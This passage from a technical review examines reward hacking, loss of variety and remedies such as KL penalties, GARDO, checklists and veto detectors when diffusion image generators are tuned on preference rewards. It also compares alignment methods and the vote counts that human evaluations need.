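The penalty may only postpone the damage. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, compared images from runs with and without it and saw similar faults at similar reward levels, though the penalised run took longer to reach them. Their evidence is visual inspection, and the results in *iADD* (2026) partly conflict with it. At a fixed reward and at a fixed level of diversity, *iADD* found that the penalty did reduce hacking, although its own method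 did better without one. For video, *Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation* (2026) found that the penalty usually improved the look of the videos while lowering the reward, which suggests that part of the unpenalised reward came from hacking.

### Penalising only suspicious images

A KL penalty holds back unusual good images as much as unusual bad ones. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, apply it only to the roughly 10% of images whose reward looks least trustworthy. For each image, they calculate:

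suspicion = share of the batch it beats on the training reward − average share it beats on two other scorers

The other scorers are ImageReward and an aesthetic model. If an image beats 95% of its batch on readable text but 20% and 30% on the other two, which average 25%, its suspicion is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, and it probably gets the penalty. GARDO also replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the generator from time to time, so the penalty doesn't keep pulling the generator back to where it started.

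GARDO's third change is to remove the step in GRPO that divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. That step gives four images that score 0.800, 0.801, 0.802 and 0.803 exactly the same advantages as four that score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Removing it means that tiny and often meaningless differences have little effect.

The table shows Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval. HPSv3 played no part in training.

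| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GRPO with KL penalty, no division | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without its diversity bonus | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO kept the full gain on GenEval and avoided most of the fall in HPSv3, though its HPSv3 score still ended below the untuned model's. The run with the ordinary penalty scored better on HPSv3 but had reached only 0.81 on GenEval. If Liang and colleagues are right, its images would also have deteriorated by the time it reached 0.95.

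A strong penalty can also prevent a generator from learning something new. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained a generator on prompts with one to nine objects and then asked for ten. The untuned model got the number right 1% of the time. Accuracy was 9% after training using GRPO with a strong penalty, 28% using GRPO with no penalty, and 38% using GARDO.

GARDO did much worse in a test by another team. *Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tuned a newer generator, Z-Image, on four rewards. GARDO had the lowest reward with all four, and with PickScore as the reward it also came last on six of the seven other measures, which cover sharpness, prompt following and image quality. A KL penalty 100 times stronger than the default gave no consistent improvement either. With GenEval as the reward, the stronger penalty improved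 prompt following but slightly lowered DeQA, the measure of technical image quality, from 3.24 to 3.17.

Zheng and colleagues argue that the direction a generator moves in matters more than how far it moves. Many image generators use classifier-free guidance, which compares the network's predictions with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference, making images sharper and more faithful to the prompt. The team's method, CCR, calculates this difference with the frozen original model during training and nudges the tuned model in the same direction. With GenEval as the reward, the GenEval score rose from 0.938 to 0.960 and DeQA rose to 4.33.

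These scores are automatic and come from a team comparing its own method with others, so GARDO may have needed different settings on Z-Image. The team also found that ordinary training did less harm on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the model in the GARDO table. A remedy that works on one generator therefore needs to be tested again on others.

### Loss of variety

Optimisation can reduce variety even when people have no complaint about any single image. Suppose the untuned model produces two compositions equally often and people like them equally well, but one scores 0.81 and the other 0.80. By the formula above, a β of 0.01 makes the first 2.7 times as common as the second. A β of 0.001 makes it 22,000 times as common, so the tuned model almost never produces the second.

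GARDO measures diversity as the average difference between images generated for the same prompt, using the vision network DINOv3. Training on GenEval without a KL penalty reduced diversity by 29%, from 21.84 to 15.60. Training on readable text for 600 steps reduced it by 17%, to 18.15. The ordinary KL penalty prevented almost all of this loss.

GARDO multiplies each above-average image's advantage by its distance from the most similar image in the group, to get more variety than the untuned model had. If two images each have an advantage of 1.2 and their distances are 0.05 and 0.30, their advantages become 0.06 and 0.36, so the near-copy counts for much less. Below-average images keep their original advantage, so the generator gets no bonus for making strange, bad pictures.

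Most evaluations in this field would miss a loss of variety. A judge who sees one image from each of two models can't tell that one model always draws the same composition.

### Updating the reward or keeping old pairs

Adv-GRPO addresses the problem by retraining the reward model against reference images whenever the generator's images score higher on average than the references. People preferred its images to Flow-GRPO's, but Mao and colleagues found that raters judged the PickScore version's image quality to be lower than untuned Stable Diffusion 3's. Retraining weakened PickScore's bias but did not remove it.

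The trigger can also miss a fault that affects only some images. If such a fault raises the score of one image in ten, the generator's average score may stay below the references' average, and the reward model will keep rewarding the fault.

SAIL instead mixes its original human pairs back into each round of self-labelling. This keeps the generator close to choices people made, but those choices concern older images, so they can't correct a fault that first appears during tuning.

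### Checklists

Another approach is to add a reward that the first one can't easily outweigh. Liang and colleagues found that training on GenEval alone produced the right objects on nearly empty backgrounds, and that adding HPS as a second reward brought the scenery back. With three rewards, the GenEval score was 0.92 instead of 0.98. The shortcuts still returned if training went on long enough.

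Ban and colleagues add a checklist for each prompt. Gemini 3 Pro turned 10,000 prompts into 182,230 yes-or-no questions, about 18 each. During training, the open model Qwen3.6-27B answers the prompt's questions for every image, and the reward is the share of yes answers. If an object is missing, questions about its colour or position count as "no".

For "a black cat on a red chair", the questions might be whether there is a cat, whether it is black, whether there is a chair, whether it is red, and whether the cat is on it. An image of a black cat on a bare floor passes the first two and fails the other three, so its reward is 0.4.

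A generator can exploit a checklist too. Trained on the checklist alone, FLUX.2-dev won only 36.6% of comparisons with its untuned version, because its images lost detail and often dropped the requested style. Adding the preference reward raised the win rate to 58.9%, but the generator then added extra objects that made a "yes" on the checklist more likely. When prompted to show toys only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the tuned model also placed a solid wooden horse on the table.

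The team therefore wrote a second checklist for detecting additions the prompt did not request. Applying it to every prompt also removed harmless scenery and left some backgrounds plain white, so the final version applies it only to the roughly three in ten prompts that a language model classed as strict, such as a request for a logo with no background.

### Detectors with a veto

The last safeguard targets faults that have already appeared. The researchers examined 205 failures from their best model and found two recurring faults. The model added unrequested garbled text, and it drifted towards photorealism when the prompt named another style. They wrote a detector question for each fault. For the second, the detector compares the new image with one from the untuned model, since it's hard to tell from one image whether a drawing has become too photographic.

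The detectors act only on the preference reward z, which the program rescales so that 0 is the batch average:

new preference reward = z − v × max(z, 0)

Here v is 1 if a relevant detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. A faulty image loses any positive preference reward, and a clean image earns nothing extra. The table compares this veto with a hypothetical bonus of 1 point for passing the detector.

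| Image | z | Fault found | After veto | With bonus instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striking, garbled text | 1.5 | Yes | 0 | 1.5 |
| Good, clean | 0.6 | No | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Dull, clean | −0.5 | No | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dull, garbled text | −0.8 | Yes | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The good clean image clearly ranks first under the veto, but under the bonus it barely beats the striking image with garbled text. The bonus also gives the dull clean image a full point just for containing no bad text, and a generator could get that point on every prompt without making its images any better.

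The next table shows Gemini's verdicts on the tuned versions of FLUX.2-dev, again as win rates against the untuned model.

| Rewards | With Arena reward model | With PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference and first checklist | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| Both checklists, second on all prompts | 60.5% | 52.0% |
| Both checklists, second on strict prompts only | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| The same, plus detectors as an added reward | 52.6% | 41.9% |
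| The same, plus detectors as a veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| Average of the models with and without the veto | 66.0% | 62.6% |

The veto worked much better than rewarding good behaviour, but it didn't improve the overall win rate over having no detectors. It did change which comparisons the model won, and clean text accounted for 9% of wins instead of 3%. Averaging the weights of the two models combined some of their strengths. On the public leaderboard, where people vote, the version with both checklists and no detectors gained 57 points over the untuned model. The averaged model gained another 12, which is within the margin of error.

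Rewarding the absence of faults doesn't always backfire. Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward by using a program to refine a vision-language model's prompt with about 200 labelled images. The model then estimates the probability that an image has no visible faults. It scored the clean image higher in 80% of their test pairs. When used as a reward alongside HPS, it raised the realism of the larger Janus-Pro from 0.47 to 0.66, although the aesthetic rating fell from 0.65 to 0.58.

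### Faults that need new human judgements

The remedies catch different faults, so developers often combine them.

| Remedy | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Large departures from the original model, including faults nobody has named | Faults the original model already makes fairly often |
| GARDO's selective penalty | Images that one scorer rates far above the others | Faults that all the scorers overlook |
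| Retraining against reference images | Visible differences from the references | Faults the references share, and wrong content that looks normal |
| Old human pairs | Drift away from earlier human choices | Faults absent from the older images |
| Checklists | Missing or unrequested content | Ugly or distorted versions of the right content |
| Veto detectors | Faults that researchers have found and described | All other faults |

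Someone has to notice a new fault before anyone can write a detector for it. Scorers are poor at noticing faults, as the 202 pairs with visible faults showed. Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of a model for which Gemini recorded 204 clear losses, so they may have picked the failures from Gemini's verdicts. If so, they would have missed any fault that Gemini overlooks.

The number of new labels can be small. About 200 images were enough for ArtifactReward, and labelling 205 failures at 30 seconds each takes less than two hours. But the labels have to describe the tuned generator's own output, so another round of tuning may require new labels.

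People are also the safest guide to when training should stop. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) notes that early stopping avoids the collapse without removing its cause. Early stopping also needs a measure other than the reward to show when quality has peaked, and Gemini and GPT-5.4 disagreed about which preference reward had improved FLUX.2-dev. A developer could save five versions during training and collect 300 blind votes comparing each with the untuned model. At five cents a vote, this would cost $75. Each win rate would have a margin of error of about 6 points, which is enough to detect a collapse like Ideogram-4's but not to choose between two similar versions.

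## How reliable the methods are when compared

Most of the methods did well in their own papers, but those papers used different human inputs, generators and tests. The table lists nine of the methods, starting with the three that collected no human labels.

| Method | Human input declared | Human labels behind its tools | Base models | Evaluation | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankDPO, Karthik and colleagues | None | Choices behind PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2.1 | SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | Automatic scores; people, 450 prompts | Preferred to SDXL tuned on human labels |
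| RealAlign, Chen and colleagues | None (512 photographs) | Choices behind PickScore | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium | Automatic scores; 18 people | Preferred to Diffusion-DPO |
| Adv-GRPO, Mao and colleagues | None (images from Qwen-Image) | Choices used to tune Qwen-Image; in one version also PickScore's | Stable Diffusion 3 | Automatic scores; people | Preferred to the untuned model for aesthetics, about 72% |
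| IPO, Zhou and colleagues | 100–400 comparisons per experiment | None when people judge | Whisper, SeamlessM4T and other audio models | Reference texts; small listening tests | SeamlessM4T gained 3.7 BLEU points |
| GAN-RM, Liu and colleagues | 500 images | Midjourney users' picks | Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL | Automatic scores; 14 volunteers | Ahead of Diffusion-DPO on the first, behind on the second |
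| DeDPO, Pham and colleagues | 1,250 choices | Choices behind PickScore, which selected the pairs | Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, PixArt-Σ | Automatic scores; about 20 raters | Closed about half the gap to 5,000 human labels, according to raters |
| PrefLens, Bansal and colleagues | 7,459 choices | Choices and ratings behind ImageReward and an aesthetic score | Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL | Automatic scores; three annotators | Ranked above the original human pairs |
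| SAIL, He and colleagues | 50,000 choices | None | Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL | Automatic scores only | Roughly level with Diffusion-DPO on 0.8 million pairs |
| Arena votes and checklists, Ban and colleagues | About 5 million votes | Unknown number behind Gemini and Qwen | FLUX.2-dev, Ideogram-4 | AI judges; blind public votes | 69 and 20 Arena points above the untuned models |

Results from different papers can't be ranked against each other, even when the methods use the same generator and scoring metric. Untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 has an average PickScore of 19.46 in the GAN-RM paper, and 20.62 or 21.37 in the SAIL paper, depending on the prompts. Tuning usually adds about 0.4, so the choice of prompts and settings can change the score several times as much as the method does.

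### Who paid for the labels

A method can be called "label-free" because its developers collected no labels, even if it relies on a scorer trained on many. ImageReward was trained on about 137,000 human comparisons, and PickScore on nearly a million. Even the aesthetic score, which ignores the prompt, comes from a small network trained on people's ratings (*Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, 2025).

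PrefLens reports using 7,459 human choices, but it also selects the damaged copies with ImageReward, which was itself trained on human comparisons. That adds about 18 unreported comparisons for each reported one.

Whether to count the hidden labels used to train a scorer depends on whether a developer can reuse an existing one. An image developer can download ImageReward for free. At five cents a comparison, its labels would cost about $6,800, or $68 per project if a hundred projects use them. A developer in a medium without such a scorer would have to pay the whole amount. The labels behind general vision-language models are harder to count because their developers rarely publish how much human feedback they used.

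Shared scorers also make the results less independent. RankDPO, RealAlign, PrefLens and DeDPO's main test all used PickScore, ImageReward or both to choose or label training pairs. If these scorers overrate saturated colours, as Mao and colleagues found for PickScore, several papers could report success for the same wrong reason. SAIL and the human-judged version of IPO avoid this problem because neither uses an outside preference scorer in training.

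### Different losses on the same 1,250 labels

The most tightly controlled comparison is in the DeDPO paper. Pham and colleagues kept the generator (Stable Diffusion 1.5), the 1,250 human labels and the 3,750 machine labels the same, and changed the training method. The rivals included:

- label smoothing, which replaces a target of 1 with something like 0.9, so that no single label counts as certain;
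- distributionally robust optimisation, which trains for the worst plausible version of the data;
- identity preference optimisation, a DPO variant that aims for a fixed margin between winner and loser;
- KTO, which learns from single outputs;
- a correction method from language models that is related to DeDPO but generates new outputs during training.

| Method | PickScore |
|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO on the mixed labels | 21.71 |
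| KTO | 21.75 |
| KTO with DeDPO's correction | 21.83 |
| Correction method from language models | 21.85 |
| DeDPO | 21.91 |

Label smoothing and distributionally robust optimisation also scored below DeDPO, which makes sense if the machine judge's errors are systematic. Suppose the judge picks the stylised image in 85% of pairs where people prefer the photorealistic one. Smoothing every label by 0.1 lowers the average target from 0.85 to 0.78, so training still favours the stylised image, but less strongly. DeDPO uses the human labels to detect that the judge favours the wrong image.

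The order of the top two is less certain. DeDPO leads the method from language models by 0.06 in PickScore and needs less than half the training time. But when Pham and colleagues doubled the human labels from 1,250 to 2,500 out of 5,000 in another experiment, DeDPO's PickScore fell by 0.06 to 21.85. More human labels should not make the generator worse, so a difference of 0.06 may be within the normal variation between training runs. The paper averages its main results over 15 random seeds, but it lists the seeds with the sampling settings, so they probably vary the test images and not the training.

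### PrefLens against other ways of making pairs

Bansal and colleagues compared PrefLens with several published methods on 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts. In SPIN-Diffusion, a generator competes with an earlier version of itself. SePPO also generates some of its own training images. SPO uses Pick-a-Pic to train a reward model that can compare half-finished images at each denoising step.

PrefLens used ImageReward and one aesthetic score to choose its pairs, and both are among the five scores in the evaluation. The table therefore gives two average win rates against the untuned model, one over all five scores and one over the three that PrefLens did not use.

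| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.5: five scores / three unused | SDXL: five scores / three unused |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO, as published | 56.9% / 59.3% | 59.4% / 61.5% |
| SPO | 63.8% / 67.1% | 72.4% / 75.3% |
| SPIN-Diffusion | 66.0% / 67.7% | not tested |
| SePPO | 67.0% / 68.8% | not tested |
| PrefLens with Diffusion-DPO | 69.2% / 70.1% | 73.7% / 75.4% |
| PrefLens with DSPO | 71.4% / 74.0% | 73.5% / 76.6% |

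When PrefLens is trained with Diffusion-DPO, its lead over SPO on SDXL disappears once the two scores used in its training are excluded. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 it still leads SePPO by 1.3 points, but this is smaller than the margin of error of about 4 points for a 70% win rate on 500 prompts. PrefLens has a clearer lead on Stable Diffusion 1.5 when trained with DSPO.

PrefLens also beat models that Bansal and colleagues trained on HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic v2, but those baselines look weak. Their win rates with Diffusion-DPO were only 52% to 54%. On SDXL, the team's own Diffusion-DPO run on Pick-a-Pic v2 reached 52.4%, while the published model, trained on the same dataset, reached 59.4%. Baselines trained with too few steps or poor settings can make any new method look good, so the published model is the better comparison here, and PrefLens still beats it comfortably.

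Three annotators ranked images from three versions of each generator: untuned, tuned on the original human pairs, and tuned on PrefLens pairs. They did this for about 100 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

| Prompts | PrefLens ranked first, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | PrefLens ranked first, SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic v2 | 49% | 60% |
| PartiPrompts | 78% | 69% |
| GenAIBench | 63% | 63% |

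Chance would give 33%, so people clearly liked the results. But the model tuned on human pairs was an easy baseline to beat. On the Pick-a-Pic prompts, annotators ranked the Stable Diffusion 1.5 version of it first 24% of the time, slightly less often than the untuned model (27%). They never saw images from SPIN-Diffusion, SePPO or SPO, so the claim that PrefLens beats those methods depends entirely on automatic scores.

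### What a second team has confirmed

Independent checks are rare, but two results have held up in another team's tests. For example, the SPIN-Diffusion paper reported that its method beat Diffusion-DPO on every automatic score, and Bansal and colleagues found the same on all five automatic scores they used.

The other result concerns SPO. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Bansal et al. found that SPO beat Diffusion-DPO by 11 points on the aesthetic score and HPSv2 and by 2 on PickScore, but tied with it on ImageReward. He et al., who used SPO as a baseline for SAIL, also found that SPO scored higher than Diffusion-DPO on the first three metrics, but it scored lower on ImageReward (0.158 against 0.206). SAIL beat SPO on ImageReward, matched it on HPSv2 and scored lower on PickScore and aesthetics.

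These checks probably reused the developers' released models. If so, they confirm the measurements but don't show that another team could repeat the training. GARDO, a safeguard against reward hacking, came last on most measures when Zheng and colleagues ran it on a generator that GARDO's developers had not tried.

### Scores that learned from the training data

PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, and most of the methods above were trained on Pick-a-Pic choices or on PickScore's labels. A higher PickScore therefore shows that the generator has moved towards the taste of Pick-a-Pic's users. That may be what the developer wants, but the score doesn't measure whether anyone else likes the images.

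ImageReward often conflicts with other preference scores. *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (2026) selected starting noise to raise one preference score and checked whether the others rose too. They did not always rise, and they rose less often when the target was ImageReward than when it was HPSv2 or PickScore. For a prompt about four dogs, one method's image scored among the best on HPSv2 and HPSv3 but lowest on ImageReward, below even the unmodified generator's image.

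DeDPO's main test has another problem, because PickScore also selected the 5,000 training pairs. Pham and colleagues reply that every method in the comparison trained on the same pairs and that PickScore labelled none of them. That rules out the most direct circularity, but the selected pairs have a strong PickScore signal, so a method that follows their human labels more closely may also raise its PickScore more than it would on ordinary pairs.

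The team's rerun on 5,000 random pairs supports this suspicion. DeDPO's PickScore lead over mixed labels on Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 0.20 to 0.06. On PixArt-Σ, where the difference between scores is greatest, the rerun gave these results:

| Labels, random pairs, PixArt-Σ | PickScore | Share of prompts with the highest ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human + 3,750 machine, mixed | 22.57 | 22.2% |
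| The same labels, corrected (DeDPO) | 22.58 | 28.7% |
| 5,000 human | 22.67 | 30.1% |

The correction closed 10% of the gap to full human labelling as measured by PickScore, and 82% as measured by ImageReward. DeDPO's advantage therefore didn't come from the selection of pairs, since it remains on a score that wasn't used to choose them. But a claim such as "as good as four times the labels" means little unless the score is named.

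PickScore sometimes stays the same when the number of human labels quadruples. On HPDv2 with Stable Diffusion 1.5, it was 21.61 with both 1,250 and 5,000 labels, while the share of prompts with the highest ImageReward rose from 18.2% to 22.5%. In such cases, PickScore can't show whether a method has made up for a shortage of human labels.

Researchers can reduce the problem by keeping some scorers out of training. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) trained on the accuracy of text in images and tested with GenEval, HPSv3 and another reward model. Its human evaluation was less independent because the only annotator was one of the authors.

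AI judges avoid the overlap with Pick-a-Pic but can exaggerate differences. *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) had 41 people and Claude Fable 5.1 compare images made with seven sampler settings. The best setting beat the worst by 214 Elo points with people and 445 with Claude, or win rates of 77% and 93%. Claude called a tie in under 1% of its comparisons and people in 15%. Thousands more votes from Claude would have made its estimate more precise but no closer to the human one.

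### How many votes a 54% win rate needs

Blind human votes are the best evidence, but many studies collect too few. *It Takes Two to Tango* (2025) examined how diffusion papers report human evaluations and found that there was no standard number of evaluators and that many papers didn't report how many they used.

Suppose raters prefer a new method's image in 54% of comparisons, about DeDPO's result against mixed labels. If the n votes are independent, the margin of error at 95% confidence is:

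1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 / n)

If a new method wins 54% of 100 votes, the margin of error is 9.8 points, so its true win rate could be anywhere from 44% to 64%, and it might be worse than the method it is compared with. With 300 votes, the range is 48% to 60%. At about 600 votes, the margin falls to 4 points and the range no longer includes 50%.

If the true rate is 54%, about half of studies with 600 votes would measure a lower rate by chance and find no significant lead. A study needs about twice as many votes for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

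| True win rate | Votes at which this result would just exclude 50% | Votes for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 2,400 | 4,900 |
| 54% | 600 | 1,220 |
| 60% | 92 | 194 |
| 70% | 21 | 47 |

Small studies can therefore show that tuning beats no tuning, where win rates of 70% are common, but they are too small to rank two good methods.

Choosing the best of several saved versions of a model can also inflate its win rate. Ban and colleagues tested five versions from each run on 1,000 prompts and reported the best result on those same prompts. If all five were equally good and their errors were independent, the winner would look about 1.5 points better than it was. The real effect is probably smaller because the versions were tested on the same prompts. The blind Arena votes came afterwards and don't have this problem.

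### Votes that repeat each other

The calculation above assumes that every vote is independent, which is rarely true. If one model draws a mangled face, six people who see that image will probably all vote against it, and the sixth vote adds little. The usual adjustment is:

effective votes = votes / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If 600 votes come from 100 prompts with six votes each, and the correlation between votes on the same prompt is 0.2, the study provides only as much information as 300 independent votes. That is no longer enough to distinguish a 54% result from 50%.

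GAN-RM's tuned model won 74.4% of the votes on 50 prompts. Even if all votes on each prompt were identical, leaving only 50 independent votes, the 95% confidence interval would be about 62% to 87%, still above an even split.

DeDPO's lead is less certain. The published interval for general preference, 50.4% to 57.7%, corresponds to about 720 independent votes without ties. But about 20 raters cast roughly 36 votes each, and votes from the same rater reflect the same taste, so they are not fully independent. By the same formula, with m as the number of votes per rater, a correlation of less than 0.01 between a rater's votes would widen the interval enough to include 50%. The lead in visual quality, at 57.3%, is more secure.

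Some teams handle this better. To estimate its margins, *Guidance as Variance Matching* repeatedly resamples raters, then each rater's votes, and excludes its authors' votes. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* resamples prompts in the same way. By contrast, Mao and colleagues resolved inconsistent annotations during their evaluation of Adv-GRPO, which may have removed mistakes but also made the 12,000 judgements less independent.

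In audio, the small number of listeners is a bigger concern. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that the reliability of people's preference ratings for synthetic speech was poor with one annotator, moderate with three or four, and close to good with nine. The IPO experiments used one or two listeners per task, so more votes from the same people could not have shown whether other listeners would agree.

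### Do the results carry over to newer generators?

Four of the nine methods in the first table used both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, which date from 2022 and 2023, and two more used one of them. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (October 2026) still compares its method with Diffusion-DPO and Diffusion-KTO on these two models. Using them keeps new results comparable with old ones and reduces the compute needed for training.

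An old generator is easy to improve because it has faults that current models mostly don't, and almost any set of good images or sensible labels can reduce them. Tuning a stronger model can make it worse. Ban and colleagues tuned FLUX.2-dev with a published recipe from DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement learning method. The recipe combines PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore with rewards for correct objects and text. The tuned model won only 29% of comparisons with the untuned one when Gemini was the judge, and 40% when GPT-5.4 was. The combination of rewards is probably the cause of the decline, since Ban and colleagues' own successful recipe uses the same algorithm.

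Results may not even carry over between two current models. On FLUX.2-dev, both AI judges preferred the version tuned on a preference reward and a checklist of requested content. On Ideogram-4, where the team also added a reward for correct text, the judges contradicted each other:

| Preference reward, Ideogram-4 | Win rate against untuned model, Gemini | Win rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Arena reward model | 40.1% | 57.9% |
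| PickScore | 52.4% | 45.1% |

None of this shows that DeDPO, PrefLens or SAIL would fail on a 2026 generator. The statistical argument for DeDPO's correction doesn't depend on the generator's age, but the benefit depends on how biased the machine judge is about the new images. A newer generator is probably a harder test for PrefLens, because a generator that never produces blurred or twisted pictures has less to learn from avoiding them.

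### A fair comparison

A fair test would give every method the same amount of human time, because the inputs in the first table are in different units. In 40 hours, one team could collect 24,000 image comparisons at six seconds each. Another could choose 1,440 example images, if finding each one means looking at 20 candidates for five seconds each. All teams would start with the same untuned 2026 generator and have the same limit on compute.

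Each team would enter two versions, one allowed to use public scorers such as PickScore and one not. The first would show what works for image developers today, and the second what would work in a medium that has no public scorer yet.

The test also needs two controls:

- Ordinary Diffusion-DPO on randomly chosen pairs, with all 40 hours spent on labels. This shows whether a cleverer method is worth the trouble.
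- Diffusion-DPO on fresh images from the generator, with labels from PickScore and no new human time. This separates the benefit of methods such as GAN-RM and SAIL from the benefit of training on new images.

Each entry should be trained three times, and voters should see images from all three runs, so that one lucky run can't decide the result. The voters should not have supplied any of the labels, and the prompts should be new. Each prompt should get only one vote per pair of methods. The organisers should also publish their analysis plan first, as *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* did when it registered its main test and limited in advance how it would split the results of a human check.

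Six entries make 15 pairings. Detecting a 54% win rate in each, with a strict correction for running 15 tests, takes about 2,200 votes per pairing, or 33,000 in all. At five cents and six seconds per vote, that comes to $1,650 and 55 hours of voting. For ten-second video clips, playing both clips once for every vote would take about 183 hours.
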